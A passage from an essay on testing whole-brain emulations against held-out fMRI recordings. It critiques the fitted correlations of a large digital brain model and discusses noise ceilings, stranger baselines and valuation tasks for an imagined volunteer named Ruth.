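Sharing distributions between neurons replaces trillions of parameters with far fewer, which they argue solves the problem of overfitting. But sharing protects much less against overfitting when the shared values can change with every reading.

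The same group's work on a smaller model suggests how much the score depends on fitting every voxel. This model has up to 20 billion neurons and covers only the cortex and the structures beneath it. For the resting state, the group fitted only the thalamus, where the match was about 0.98, and let its activity drive the rest of the model. The average match over all voxels was 0.62. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but 0.62 is the more informative number.

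When they fitted more regions in a version with one billion neurons, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.67. Some of that rise is automatic because the average includes the newly fitted voxels. The added regions included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. If the fitted scan were one of valuation, a value signal in that region would no longer be an independent result.

### Thirty pictures

In the rating task, Feng saw a picture for three seconds and then had four seconds to rate how pleasant he found it, on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody has equations that would turn a picture into the right input for the model, so the team used assimilation again, this time on the primary visual cortex. They adjusted the current flowing into its neurons until the simulated signal there matched what the scanner had recorded while Feng looked at the pictures. The resulting activity then spread through the rest of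 the model, whose conductances they kept from the resting state.

In the visual region the correlation was over 0.98, but this is again a fitted number. The average over the brain was 0.53 (0.52 in a figure caption). The average is closer to a real test because the team had not adjusted the other regions to the picture scan and kept the delay they had chosen for the resting brain.

But the 0.53 still depends on a signal taken from the same scan. Pictures appeared at fairly regular intervals, and breathing and heartbeat affect blood flow throughout the brain, so the signals in many regions of Feng's brain probably rose and fell with the signal in his visual cortex. A simulated region that only echoed the visual input would match them to some extent. Correlating each voxel's recorded signal directly with the recorded signal from the visual cortex would give a baseline for judging how much the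 model adds, but Lu and colleagues don't report one.

The match was 0.79 in the cerebellum but only 0.37 in the subcortex and 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual input matched better, with a correlation of 0.678 across regions. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal spreads along the brain's real architecture, which is plausible. But the subcortex, where the match was weak, contains the ventral striatum, one of the two places where researchers most reliably find value signals. Lu and colleagues give no separate figure for the other, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

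An experiment on the smaller model makes the role of the architecture less clear. The group cut the connections from the primary visual cortex to both of the main visual pathways. The match in the hippocampus fell from 0.49 to 0.41, but the match across the whole brain hardly changed. Although the signal could still spread through the visual cortex's other connections, the whole-brain match can't have depended much on the two main pathways.

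### How the simulation produced a rating

The team calculated the simulated brain's ratings from its activity, using a decoder, a formula that turns brain activity into a score. They first estimated how strongly each voxel had responded to each picture, both in Feng's brain and in the simulation. Then they fitted the decoder to Feng's real responses and ratings using LASSO, a method that gives most voxels a weight of zero. Finally, they applied the same weights to the simulated responses. The resulting scores correlated with Feng's ratings at 0.575, so they account for about a third of the variation in his ratings.

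Lu and colleagues describe training the decoder on the same 30 pictures they used to test the simulation. In the article and the manuscript's supplement, they do not mention cross-validation or keeping any trials out of the decoder's training, so readers cannot tell from these whether they held out any trials. They also do not mention how they decided how many voxels to keep.

If so, this would be an indirect form of circular analysis. Suppose Feng was drowsy during one picture, so his visual cortex responded weakly, and he happened to give that picture a low rating. The decoder could learn to connect the weak response with the low rating. Because the team had fed the simulation his visual signal, it would also respond weakly at that moment, and the decoder would correctly give a low score for a reason unrelated to the picture.

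This effect could be large. With thousands of voxels and only 30 trials, a decoder can reproduce the ratings almost perfectly from noise. Suppose it did, and the simulated responses correlated with the real ones at 0.53 from trial to trial, with independent errors in different voxels. The predicted ratings would then correlate with the real ones at about 0.53 or somewhat more, even if Feng's brain activity contained no information about how much he liked the pictures. The reported 0.575 is close to that. However, 0.53 is the correlation over the whole scan, which may differ from the correlation from trial to trial, and LASSO normally stops a decoder from fitting noise so completely. The team has published its data and code, so other researchers could check.

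The table sorts the main results by how far the builders had already used the data in question.

| Reported correlation | What it compares | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | Signal at rest, all voxels | Fitted |
| Over 0.98 | Signal in the visual input region during the pictures | Fitted |
| 0.53 | Signal during the pictures, average over the brain | Partly fitted, because the input comes from the same scan |
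| 0.37 and 0.35 | The same, in the subcortex and the brainstem | Partly fitted, for the same reason |
| 0.575 | Predicted and actual ratings | Partly fitted, because the decoder also learned from his real responses and ratings |

None of these is a pure prediction. Lu and colleagues write that fitting BOLD signals voxel by voxel does little to validate the model's value for neuroscience, and that this needs further investigation.

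### How uncertain the 0.575 is

Even if the test was clean, 30 trials can't pin down a correlation very precisely. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of trials, and convert back. For 0.575, z is 0.655. With 30 trials the margin is 0.377, so the interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.77.

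Lu and colleagues print a much narrower interval, from 0.435 to 0.688. The formula gives exactly this interval for 31 trials, the number their degrees of freedom imply, if you add and subtract one standard error instead of 1.96. Such an interval has about 68% coverage, not 95%. Their interval for the link between connections and match looks too narrow for the same reason. They also report a two-sided P-value of 0.00036, but that is the one-sided value, and the two-sided value is about 0.0007. Correcting these errors still leaves evidence of a correlation, but its true size could be anywhere from weak to strong.

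The group's other results give mixed support. In a test where a participant rated sounds, the team fitted the smaller model's primary auditory cortex, and the predicted ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.585. This makes it less likely that the picture result was a fluke, but the decoder worked in the same way and may share its fault. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of over 0.65 between the model and its biological counterpart in the picture task, higher than either 2024 figure.

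### What would make it a test of valuation

The simplest control is to train a second decoder that uses only the visual input region. Pleasant pictures may be brighter or hold attention longer, so the visual cortex alone might contain enough information to predict the ratings. If this decoder predicted them as well as the whole simulated brain did, the rest of the model would not have improved the predictions. Researchers would have to train both decoders on some trials and test them on others.

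Shuffling the wiring would show whether Feng's connections matter. The group tried something like this with the smaller model, gradually replacing long-range connections with local ones. At rest, the match got worse. But they reused the inputs they had fitted with the original wiring, and Liu found that transferring the tuning this way favours the real wiring. For the rating of sounds, they write that both the match and the predicted ratings improved as the wiring was destroyed, but then conclude that the damage had the same effect as at rest, so one of these statements must be a mistake.

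The benchmark suggested for Ruth, a model built from someone else's brain, would be even more useful here. Most people find a sunset more pleasant than a car park, so a model with another person's wiring, driven by Feng's visual signal, might predict his ratings almost as well as a model with his own wiring.

It would also help to drop the decoder, name the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in advance, and check whether its simulated activity rises with the ratings. This would test whether the simulation has a value signal where people have one, whereas a decoder can find a useful pattern anywhere in the brain, including in regions that respond to colour or faces.

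Predicting ratings of new pictures would be the hardest test. The team could train the decoder on some of the pictures and predict Feng's ratings of others, but the present method replays recorded visual responses, so it would still need a recording of his response to each new picture. This is a serious limit for Ruth. If she never saw a pistachio cake in the scanner, her engineers would have no visual signal to feed into the model and couldn't use this method to find out whether it would want one.

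## How different the reserved recordings must be, and what score is a pass

Ruth's engineers could hold back the last ten trials of a bidding session, or a whole session from another month, when she hadn't eaten since the night before. Both would count as reserved recordings, because neither would have been used in the tuning. But the ten trials would be a much easier test, because Ruth was lying in the same position, in the same mood, and bidding for the same sort of snack as a few minutes earlier.

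A fault in the emulation affects the score only if the reserved recordings come from a situation where the fault makes a difference. The table lists recordings roughly from most to least similar to the tuning data. In its example, the engineers tuned the emulation on one session in which Ruth bid for familiar snacks after lunch.

| Reserved recordings | An unfaithful emulation that would fail | An unfaithful emulation that could still pass |
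|---|---|---|
| Later trials of the same session | One that matches random noise in the tuned trials | One that reproduces her mood that afternoon |
| The same snacks on another day | One that reproduces her mood that afternoon | One whose signal follows how often she has eaten a snack |
| New snacks, some of them tempting and unfamiliar | One whose signal follows how often she has eaten a snack | One with the right value signal and no route from it to action |
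| A new task, such as squeezing a grip for prizes | One with the right value signal and no route from it to action | One that behaves like her only when she is rested and fed |
| A region that the engineers left out of the tuning | One with wrong connections between the tuned regions and this one | One in which the wrong neurons add up to the right total |
| EEG instead of fMRI | One with the right slow signal and the wrong timing | One with faults deep in the brain, where EEG picks up little |
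| The same task when she is hungry or exhausted | One whose wants never change with the state of the body | One that goes wrong in grief or illness, if she was never scanned in them |
| An intervention, such as a drug or a magnetic pulse | One that produces the right activity by the wrong causes | One with wrong causes that the intervention doesn't touch |

Randomly chosen trials from a session are even closer to the tuning data than the last ten trials are. The blood response to a snack lasts more than ten seconds and overlaps with the response to the next snack, so a reserved trial shares part of its signal with the tuning trials on either side.

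An fMRI scan covers the whole brain, so the engineers would have to leave a region out on purpose, as the Fudan group did when it fitted only the thalamus of its smaller model. The left-out region is still recorded at the same time as the tuning data, so breathing and heartbeat could produce part of the match, as they may have done in the Digital Brain's picture task. Scoring the left-out region on a different session would be better.

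Recordings made during interventions are the most informative kind to reserve, because they show what causes what. In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) review models that try to link drugs acting on receptors to whole-brain signals. They conclude that matching whole-brain signals doesn't identify a unique molecular cause, and they want researchers to judge models partly by which interventions the models can represent. Ruth could volunteer for a mild intervention such as transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which researchers hold a coil against the scalp and its pulses briefly disturb the cortex underneath. The pulses don't directly reach the ventral striatum, so an emulation with faults there might still pass.

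The order in the table isn't strict. A new snack in the same session may be an easier test than a familiar snack on an empty stomach. The engineers can also combine differences, for example by testing new snacks on another day when Ruth is hungry. But if the emulation fails such a test, they won't know which difference caused the failure.

### Choosing tests to suit the job

Hydrologists have a sensible rule for choosing among tests like these. Their models calculate a river's flow from the rain that falls on its catchment, the land that drains into it. They calibrate the models on past measurements and then often want to use them where no measurements exist, such as on a river without a gauge or in a future climate. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, argued that the test should become harder as the job does:

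* To predict a measured river in an unchanged climate, calibrate on one part of its record and test on the rest.
* To predict an unmeasured river, calibrate on one similar river and test on another, then swap them.
* To predict a measured river in a wetter climate, calibrate on its dry years and test on its wet ones.
* To predict an unmeasured river in a wetter climate, calibrate on the dry years of one similar river and test on the wet years of another.

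Klemeš wrote that this scheme contained no new ideas, and that passing it completely was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* applies a version of the scheme to three models and three catchments in Zimbabwe. In *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions* (2012), Coron, Andréassian and colleagues showed that the harder tests matter. They ran three models on 216 Australian catchments, using every possible combination of calibration and test periods. The models did worse when average rainfall differed between the two periods, and those calibrated in wetter years tended to predict too much water in drier ones.

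Ruth's emulation would fall at the hard end of this scheme. It might wake up in an artificial body or a virtual world and live there for years, and nobody can record Ruth in that situation. By Klemeš's rule, the engineers should reserve the recordings that differ from the tuning data in the ways that the emulation's life will differ from an afternoon of bidding for snacks in a scanner. For example, if the emulation will get hungry, they should tune it on sessions recorded after meals and test it on sessions recorded before meals.

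Ruth will have no recordings for some of the changes, such as the move to a new body. For those the engineers would need an equivalent of the similar river. They could emulate a mouse, put the emulation in an artificial body, and compare it with other mice of the same strain that had been through a comparable upheaval. This would test the engineers' method but would not show whether it had worked for Ruth.

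### Familiar and unfamiliar films

The 2025 round of the Algonauts Project, a competition in predicting brain activity, measured the difference between near and distant tests. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Four people watched almost 80 hours of film and television in an fMRI scanner. Entrants received 65 hours of these recordings for training, covering the first six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films.

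For six months, entrants could predict the four people's withheld responses to season seven and check their scores as often as they liked. In the final week, the organisers revealed two hours of new films, of a kind they had kept secret until then, and allowed each entrant at most ten attempts. Only the new films counted towards the prize. The score was the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals, averaged over 1,000 brain regions, the films and the four people.

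The organisers' own simple model scored 0.20 on season seven and 0.09 on the new films. The winner was TRIBE, a network from Meta (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, *TRIBE*, 2025). It uses existing AI models to convert a film's pictures, sound and dialogue into numbers, then learns to predict brain activity from those numbers. It scored 0.32 on season seven and 0.21 on the new films. TRIBE lost a third of its score on the unfamiliar material and the simple model lost more than half, so TRIBE scored 1.6 times as high as the simple model on season seven and 2.4 times as high on the new films.

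TRIBE's scores also varied between the new films. It scored highest on *Pulp Fiction* (0.26), in which, as in *Friends*, people mostly sit around and talk. It scored 0.19 on a wildlife documentary and 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film. Some of the drop may not be due to TRIBE, since any model would have scored lower on the Chaplin film if the four people's brains responded to it less consistently.

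The test with new films could distinguish good models from poor ones, but it couldn't distinguish between the good ones. In *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, Scotti and Tripathy (2025), whose team came fourth, describe how different the leading entries were. The first two were transformers, the third was a recurrent network, and theirs was entirely linear, yet all four scored between 0.209 and 0.215. They think the order was determined by how each team averaged the predictions of many versions of its model. Since four such different models scored almost the same on films that none of them trained on, the score is weak evidence of whether a model works the way the brain does.

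### New mice and new kinds of picture

Ruth's engineers will be short of recordings, and a study of mice shows how much recordings from other brains can help. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used recordings from eight mice to train the core of the mouse vision network described earlier. They then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse, using 4 to 76 minutes of its responses to natural videos.

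They tested the network on other natural videos and on five kinds of stimulus left out of all training: photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. A score of 1 is the best a perfect model could do given the noise in the recordings. On natural videos, less than 30 minutes of a new mouse's recordings were enough for a median score above 0.65, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. On the striped patches, 16 minutes were enough for a median above 0.55, and the networks trained from scratch again needed over an hour.

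The networks also reproduced fine details of single cells. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference in the networks, the predicted angle typically differed from the real one by only 4 degrees. The networks are not emulations, since they cover only vision during passive viewing, yet they passed these tests on entirely new stimuli.

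One mouse in the study was in a position like Ruth's. Researchers recorded it in 14 sessions, averaging 42 minutes of training data each, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of its brain. Networks trained from scratch on one session had median scores of 0.48 to 0.65 on reserved videos, depending on the session. Networks that used the other mice's core scored 0.58 to 0.76. Ruth's engineers would be right to use other people's recordings in the same way. But a network that starts as a good model of the average brain can score well before it has learned anything about Ruth.

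d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues trained TRIBE v2, the successor to TRIBE, on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, May 2026). They tested it on 695 other people who had listened to stories or watched films. Without further training, it predicted each group's average response better than most members' own scans did. Tuning it on up to an hour of one person's scans improved its predictions for that person, making them two to four times as accurate as those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same scans.

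d'Ascoli and colleagues write that TRIBE v2 still treats the brain as "a passive observer". That matters for anyone interested in wants. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) describes an attempt to get from TRIBE's predictions to something that viewers choose to do. The researchers predicted the brain's response to the first minute of each video and reduced it to one number per second, the overall strength of the response across the cortex. That number didn't predict which moments viewers went back to watch again. It is a crude summary, since it gives regions that track value no more weight than any others, but the result shows that predicting how brains respond to a film isn't the same as predicting what people want more of.

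### The highest score a perfect emulation could reach

The noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could reach on a given set of recordings. It is below 1 because part of every recording is noise that no model could predict. TRIBE's winning score of 0.21 is therefore better judged against the noise ceiling than against 1.

Suppose Ruth bids for the same snacks in two sessions, and the readings from her ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlate at 0.4 between them. This figure is the reliability of the recordings. It means that 40% of the variance in each session is signal, which comes back when she sees the same snack again, and 60% is noise. A perfect model would output exactly the signal. Since the noise is unrelated to the signal, the covariance between the model and the readings is just the variance of the signal, 0.4. If the total variance of the readings is 1, then

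correlation = 0.4 ÷ (√0.4 × √1) = √0.4 ≈ 0.63

An emulation that scored 0.5 on these recordings would therefore have reached 79% of the ceiling.

Averaging recordings raises the ceiling. If two sessions each have a reliability of 0.4, their average has a reliability of 2 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 0.4), or 0.57, and the ceiling becomes 0.76. Engineers have to use the ceiling for the recordings they scored against. For TRIBE, d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the ceiling from two films that each person had watched twice, using the formula for the average of two viewings, and found that the model reached 0.54 of it on average. If they scored the model against single viewings, the correct ceiling would be lower and TRIBE's share of it higher. They describe 0.54 as the share of the explainable variance, but it is a ratio of correlations, and the share of variance is its square, about 30%.

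A ceiling is also only as accurate as the reliability estimate behind it. If Ruth saw 40 snacks twice and the two sets of readings correlated at 0.4, the formula used above for the Digital Brain's ratings gives a 95% interval for that correlation from 0.10 to 0.63, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.79. A laboratory that reported only "79% of the ceiling" would leave out most of the uncertainty.

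Some of what the calculation treats as noise is real variation in Ruth's responses. If she was thinking about her brother during the second session, that changed her responses in a way that an emulation shown only the same snacks couldn't predict. She may also be bored by seeing a snack a second time. Both effects lower the reliability, and therefore the ceiling, even if the scanner works perfectly.

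The right test also depends on whom the model is supposed to predict. *RABBiT* (2026), which presents a model of how the brain responds to speech, compares TRIBE v2's predictions with the average response of a group of listeners, and uses a ceiling based on how well people agree with each other. That suits a model of listeners in general, but for Ruth the ceiling has to come from her own repeated sessions.

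### Ruth's repeat session and a stranger's brain

The ceiling gives the top of the scale. To judge a score that falls below it, the engineers need something to compare it with.

It is useful to compare an emulation's score with how well the person's own first session predicts a repeat session. In the example, Ruth's first session predicts her second with a score of 0.4. An emulation might be expected to at least match that score, which is easy to beat because the first session contains scanner noise and a model's output doesn't. The same difference explains how TRIBE v2 could predict a group's average response better than the typical member's scan did. On the cleanest of the four sets of recordings, its predictions correlated with that average at about 0.4, twice as well as the typical scan.

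An emulation has some noise too, since its neurons won't fire exactly the same way every time. If all the noise in Ruth's recordings came from her brain, a single run of a perfect emulation would score about 0.4, like Ruth herself. If it all came from the scanner, a single run would score 0.63. Averaging many runs would bring the score close to 0.63 in both cases, so the engineers should do that before comparing the score with the ceiling.

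The other comparison is with a model built from other people's data. The simplest version uses another person's recordings of the same task, or the average of many people's recordings. The most demanding version is the benchmark suggested earlier, an emulation of another person's brain tuned to Ruth's recordings.

### How an average brain can pass

Most people prefer chocolate to plain crackers, so much of Ruth's value signal is the same as anyone's. Suppose signal makes up 40% of the variance, with 30 percentage points common to nearly everyone and 10 specific to Ruth. The expected scores are then:

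| What the engineers compare with Ruth's reserved session | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| A perfect emulation, averaged over many runs | 0.63 |
| The average of many other people | 0.55 |
| Ruth's own earlier session | 0.40 |
| One other person's session | 0.30 |

(The average of many people leaves only the common signal, so its correlation with Ruth's readings is √0.3. These figures are invented, and the real share of common signal would depend on the task.)

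An emulation that reproduced only what people have in common could pass any test that didn't compare it with the average of many other people. Suppose Ruth's emulation scores 0.50. That is better than her own earlier session, far better than another person's session, and 79% of the ceiling. But the average of many other people, which includes no data from Ruth, scores higher.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group average from everything and score the remainder. The remainder of Ruth's recordings has a variance of 0.7, of which 0.1 is signal, so a perfect emulation would score √(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or 0.38, and the group average would score zero. The highest possible score is lower than before, but the test needs fewer trials. If the trials are independent, the engineers would need about 50 to have an 80% chance of showing that a perfect emulation captured something personal. Comparing the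 full correlations instead, 0.63 against 0.55, would take about 180.

Subtracting the average also helps with choosing the stimuli. A set of snacks that everyone ranks in the same order is almost useless for distinguishing Ruth from other people. Snacks that people disagree about, such as liquorice, are much more useful. The next section discusses which valuation tasks distinguish people best.

### Telling a person from a stranger

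Whole-brain network models of real people show how much of a good score can come from features that everybody's brain shares. Modellers usually score such a model by correlating its functional connectivity with the person's.

Scores for individuals have often been modest. *Modeling Brain Dynamics in Brain Tumor Patients Using the Virtual Brain* reports an average of 0.33 for models of patients and healthy volunteers, which it says is similar to other studies. The models that did well were mostly of people whose diffusion scans already resembled their functional connectivity. *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease* reports 0.45 for 30 patients, and every patient's model did better than the diffusion scan alone. That comparison is a useful check, but it doesn't show whether each model resembles its own patient more than the other patients.

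Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, did check this for 100 people. They started each model from the person's own diffusion scan. They then adjusted every connection in the scan separately, rather than one overall coupling strength, until the simulated connectivity matched the person's as well as possible.

Most such models allow only cooperative connections, in which more activity in one region raises activity in another. Luppi and colleagues compared these with models that also allowed competitive connections, in which more activity in one region lowers activity in another. About a quarter of the connections in those models became competitive. The researchers then also compared each person's model with the scans of the other 99 people.

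| Average correlation with recorded connectivity | Cooperative only | Competitive allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its own person | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| A model and a stranger (own score minus the reported gap) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Gap between the two | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Group average of models and group average of people | 0.42 | 0.87 |

With only cooperative connections, a model of one person matched a stranger about 70% as well as it matched the person it was built from. Also allowing competitive connections nearly doubled the gap between the two scores. But even these better models matched strangers at 0.43, close to the Alzheimer's models' score on their own patients.

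The gap of 0.31 is probably too large, because Luppi and colleagues had fitted each model to the scan it matched so well. If 100 people had identical brains and their scans differed only by noise, a flexible model fitted to each scan would reproduce some of that scan's noise. It would therefore match its own scan better than anyone else's, producing a gap even though the brains were the same.

Luppi and colleagues answer the charge of overfitting by pointing out that competitive connections also improved the match with other people, which fitting noise wouldn't do. This is a good argument that competitive connections capture something real about brains in general, but it doesn't show how much of the larger gap is personal. Measuring that would require scoring each model on a scan of the same person that wasn't used to fit it.

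*A multi-modal, asymmetric, weighted, and signed description of anatomical connectivity* describes a test of that kind on a different type of model. The researchers fitted connection strengths to three of each person's four resting scans and predicted activity in the fourth. The errors were smaller on that scan than on other people's scans, so the models had learned something personal that lasted across scans. But the personal strengths correlated at 0.66 with the strengths for the whole group, so much of what the models had learned was common to the group.

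*Parcellation-induced variation of empirical and simulated brain connectomes* reports that simulated networks resembled the recorded ones on average over the group, but did not reproduce how individuals differed from one another. *The structural grammar of integration and competition in the human connectome* reports that predictions became much less accurate when researchers ran a person's model on another person's wiring. This does not prove that the wiring is personal, because the researchers kept the parameters they had fitted to the first person's wiring, and Liu showed that transferring parameters this way biases the comparison in favour of the original wiring.

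Even reliably telling people apart at rest would be only indirect evidence that an emulation wants what Ruth wants. A resting scan might identify her by the layout of her blood vessels or by how much she fidgets, and an emulation could reproduce both without sharing her liking for almonds.

### Setting the pass mark

The engineers could also use the stranger comparison to set a pass mark without guessing what a good correlation is. Suppose 19 other people of about Ruth's age and background do the same bidding sessions as she did. The engineers subtract the group average from every recording and from the emulation's output, then correlate the remaining emulation signal with each person's remaining signal. If the emulation has captured nothing personal, Ruth's correlation is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 20th, so it would rank first by luck one time in 20.

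This takes far less work than emulating 19 other brains, because the other people only have to be scanned. People with unusually clean recordings will tend to get correlations further from zero, so the engineers should divide each person's correlation by that person's own ceiling. They should also choose comparison people who are as similar to Ruth as possible. Ruth could easily finish ahead of 19 students from another country if the emulation had only learned what people of her generation eat, so finishing ahead of her sister would be stronger evidence that the emulation matches Ruth in particular.

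Coming first is only a minimum. Suppose Ruth's emulation comes first with a correlation of 0.20 after the engineers subtract the average, and the ceiling is 0.38. It would account for (0.20 ÷ 0.38)², or about 28%, of the repeatable variation that is peculiar to Ruth. That would be good evidence that the emulation captures some of her tastes but misses most of them, at least as far as the scanner can measure them.

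The engineers would need to repeat all this for each kind of reserved recording, because the ceiling and the strangers' scores change with the situation. For example, hunger makes nearly everyone value food more, so the average person may score well on a test of whether Ruth's value signals rise before a meal. Ruth may differ from others in losing interest in sweets when she is hungry and wanting only salt. An emulation could easily rank first among the 20 after lunch and eleventh before it. It would then have learned what Ruth likes but not how hunger changes her preferences, and the engineers would know which part of the model to examine next.

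## Which recordings of valuation to reserve as checks on motivation

Only six of Ruth's twenty sessions are directly about what she wants. In four she bid for snacks, and in two she squeezed a hand grip for prizes. Even if her engineers reserved all six, the test would be narrow. She bid only for food and couldn't bid below zero, so the bidding sessions contain almost no information about what she dislikes. She can record better sessions while she is alive, if someone tells her which ones are needed.

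Reserved recordings should depend on what Ruth wants, not only on what she sees. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) used brain activity to predict which of two food packages people would choose, with up to 61.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%. But some of the predictive activity came from a region that processes vision, so an emulation with a good visual system and no desires might do well on a test like that.

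The recording should also be repeatable in Ruth. If her response to a snack changes at random from month to month, a mismatch can't count against the emulation, so she needs at least two sessions of each kind to estimate the noise ceiling. The recording should also differ from the fitted data in a way that would make a plausible but wrong emulation fail.

Finally, the reserved recording should be paired with real choices. Brain activity needs interpreting, because somebody has to decide that a rise in a certain region means wanting. If Ruth picks the almonds over the crisps and then gets to eat them, her choice needs much less interpreting. The engineers can give the emulation the same choice and compare the two directly. But a program that had merely learned her habits could also reproduce her choices, so the best evidence is a match on both her choices and her brain activity.

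### Looking first and choosing later

Ruth could look at pictures of goods in the scanner without deciding anything, then choose between them afterwards. In Smith, Bernheim and colleagues' *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2013), people looked at 100 snacks during a scan. They learned only after the scan that they would choose between 50 pairs of the snacks, and that one choice would be carried out for real. Because they didn't know that choices were coming, activity during the scan shouldn't reflect a decision about which button to press.

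Smith and colleagues then built a separate prediction model for each person. They fitted it to 48 of the 50 choices, predicted the remaining two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50. The models beat guessing for just over half of the people, and for those people they predicted 68.2% of choices correctly, or about 34 of 50. Guessing would get 34 or more right less than 1% of the time. The models' probabilities implied a success rate of 72.9%, slightly higher than the actual rate.

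The method didn't work reliably for nearly half of the people. Ruth may be one of them, and she should find out early, while she can still use her scanner time for something else.

Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues had already found in *Choice from Non-Choice* (2011) that activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex while people merely looked at goods predicted the choices they later made outside the scanner. In *An automatic valuation system in the human brain* (2009), Lebreton and colleagues showed people pictures of faces, houses and paintings and asked them to rate either how pleasant each picture was or how old its subject was. After the scan, people chose between pairs of the pictures. The value regions reflected their preferences in both tasks, so the signal appears even when people are thinking about something else.

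The age task would make a good reserved session. Engineers who had seen only bidding sessions might produce an emulation whose value signal appears only when it has to name a price. Ruth's own signal should also appear while she guesses the age of a house.

But of all the candidates, looking at pictures in a scanner is also the most similar to the films that the engineers will have used for tuning. It doesn't separate value from familiarity unless some of the goods are new to Ruth, like the pistachio cake. The surprise works only once, so she should do all the viewing sessions before she makes any of the choices.

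### From snacks to books and train tickets

If Ruth's brain puts different kinds of goods on one scale, the engineers can fit the emulation to recordings of her valuing food and test it on recordings of her valuing other goods. Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, scanned people while they made real decisions about buying food, other consumer goods and gambles for money. The first of their two experiments had nineteen participants. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much people valued all three kinds of goods.

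If Ruth would pay €3 for a bag of almonds and €3 for a second-hand paperback, then on this account her response in that area should be about the same for both. An emulation that has learned the taste of snacks but not what they are worth to her will predict her response to the almonds correctly but not her response to the paperback.

The whole region may not share one scale. When researchers later looked at fine patterns of activity instead of averages, they found a shared code in the upper part of the region, and separate codes for food and for consumer goods lower down. This makes the test harder to pass, because an emulation that gets the food code right may still get the consumer goods code wrong.

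Studies also differ on where the shared signal is clearest. According to the review *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a pooled analysis found that only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of each type of reward separately. *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* compared goods people buy for pleasure with goods they buy for use and found a shared signal in the ventral striatum.

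The largest of these analyses, *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013), supports both regions. The researchers pooled 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants and looked for places where activity rose with value more often than it fell, both when people were deciding and when they received something, and both for money and for things like juice, music and attractive faces. Two clusters met all these criteria, one in the ventral striatum and the other in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

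Their figures also suggest scoring the prefrontal signal at the moment of decision. Of the 27 studies that looked for a positive effect of value at that moment, 22 reported one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, compared with 72 of the 140 that looked when people received the outcome.

An experimenter can only auction things they can hand over, and many of the things Ruth cares about most aren't for sale. She could still bid for a train ticket to visit her sister, a concert she would attend with a friend, or a donation to a charity she supports. These bids would roughly measure how much she values those people and causes, which the engineers can't learn from her bids for food.

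### What a later reward is worth

How much a person discounts rewards that arrive later is one of the most individual measures available. Economists often describe it with

value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × days of delay)

where k is larger for impatient people. In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher scanned people who chose between $20 straight away and a larger sum later. The participants' values of k differed widely. In the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain's inner surface, activity followed the value that each person's own choices implied.

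Ruth could be offered €30 in 10 days or €40 in 100 days. If her discount rate k is 0.01 per day, the €30 is worth 30 ÷ 1.1, or about €27, to her now, and the €40 is worth 40 ÷ 2, or €20. For a more patient person with a k of 0.002, the €30 is worth about €29 and the €40 about €33. Ruth's value signal should therefore be higher for the €30, and the patient person's should be higher for the €40. An emulation that had learned only how people in general respond to money could easily get the order wrong.

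This solves much of the problem of the average brain. Because k comes from a few dozen choices on paper, the engineers can choose, before anyone scans Ruth, pairs of offers that they know she ranks differently from most people.

Because k is a single number, engineers who learned it could adjust the emulation until it was impatient enough, without getting anything else about Ruth right. The paper choices therefore need the same protection as the brain recordings.

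### Eating until you have had enough

Eating changes what Ruth wants without changing what she sees. In 2003, Jay Gottfried, John O'Doherty and Raymond Dolan taught people that some images came before the smell of vanilla and others before the smell of peanut butter. The participants then ate one of those foods until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the images paired with that food produced weaker responses in the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes and overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, even though the images hadn't changed. Responses to the images paired with the other food did not weaken.

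Vivian Valentin, Anthony Dickinson and O'Doherty extended this to actions in 2007. Their participants learned that different choices earned chocolate milk or tomato juice, then filled up on one. Afterwards they chose again without receiving either drink, so they couldn't learn anything new from the taste. They still chose the action for the unwanted drink less often, and orbitofrontal activity for that action fell. To do this, a person has to connect the action with what it brings and how much they want it now. An emulation that had only learned which action scored well would keep choosing it.

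Ruth could look at pictures of almonds and crisps, eat almonds until she had had enough, and look at the pictures again. The crisps are there because she may simply be tired or bored the second time. The engineers would calculate

satiety effect = (almonds before − almonds after) − (crisps before − crisps after)

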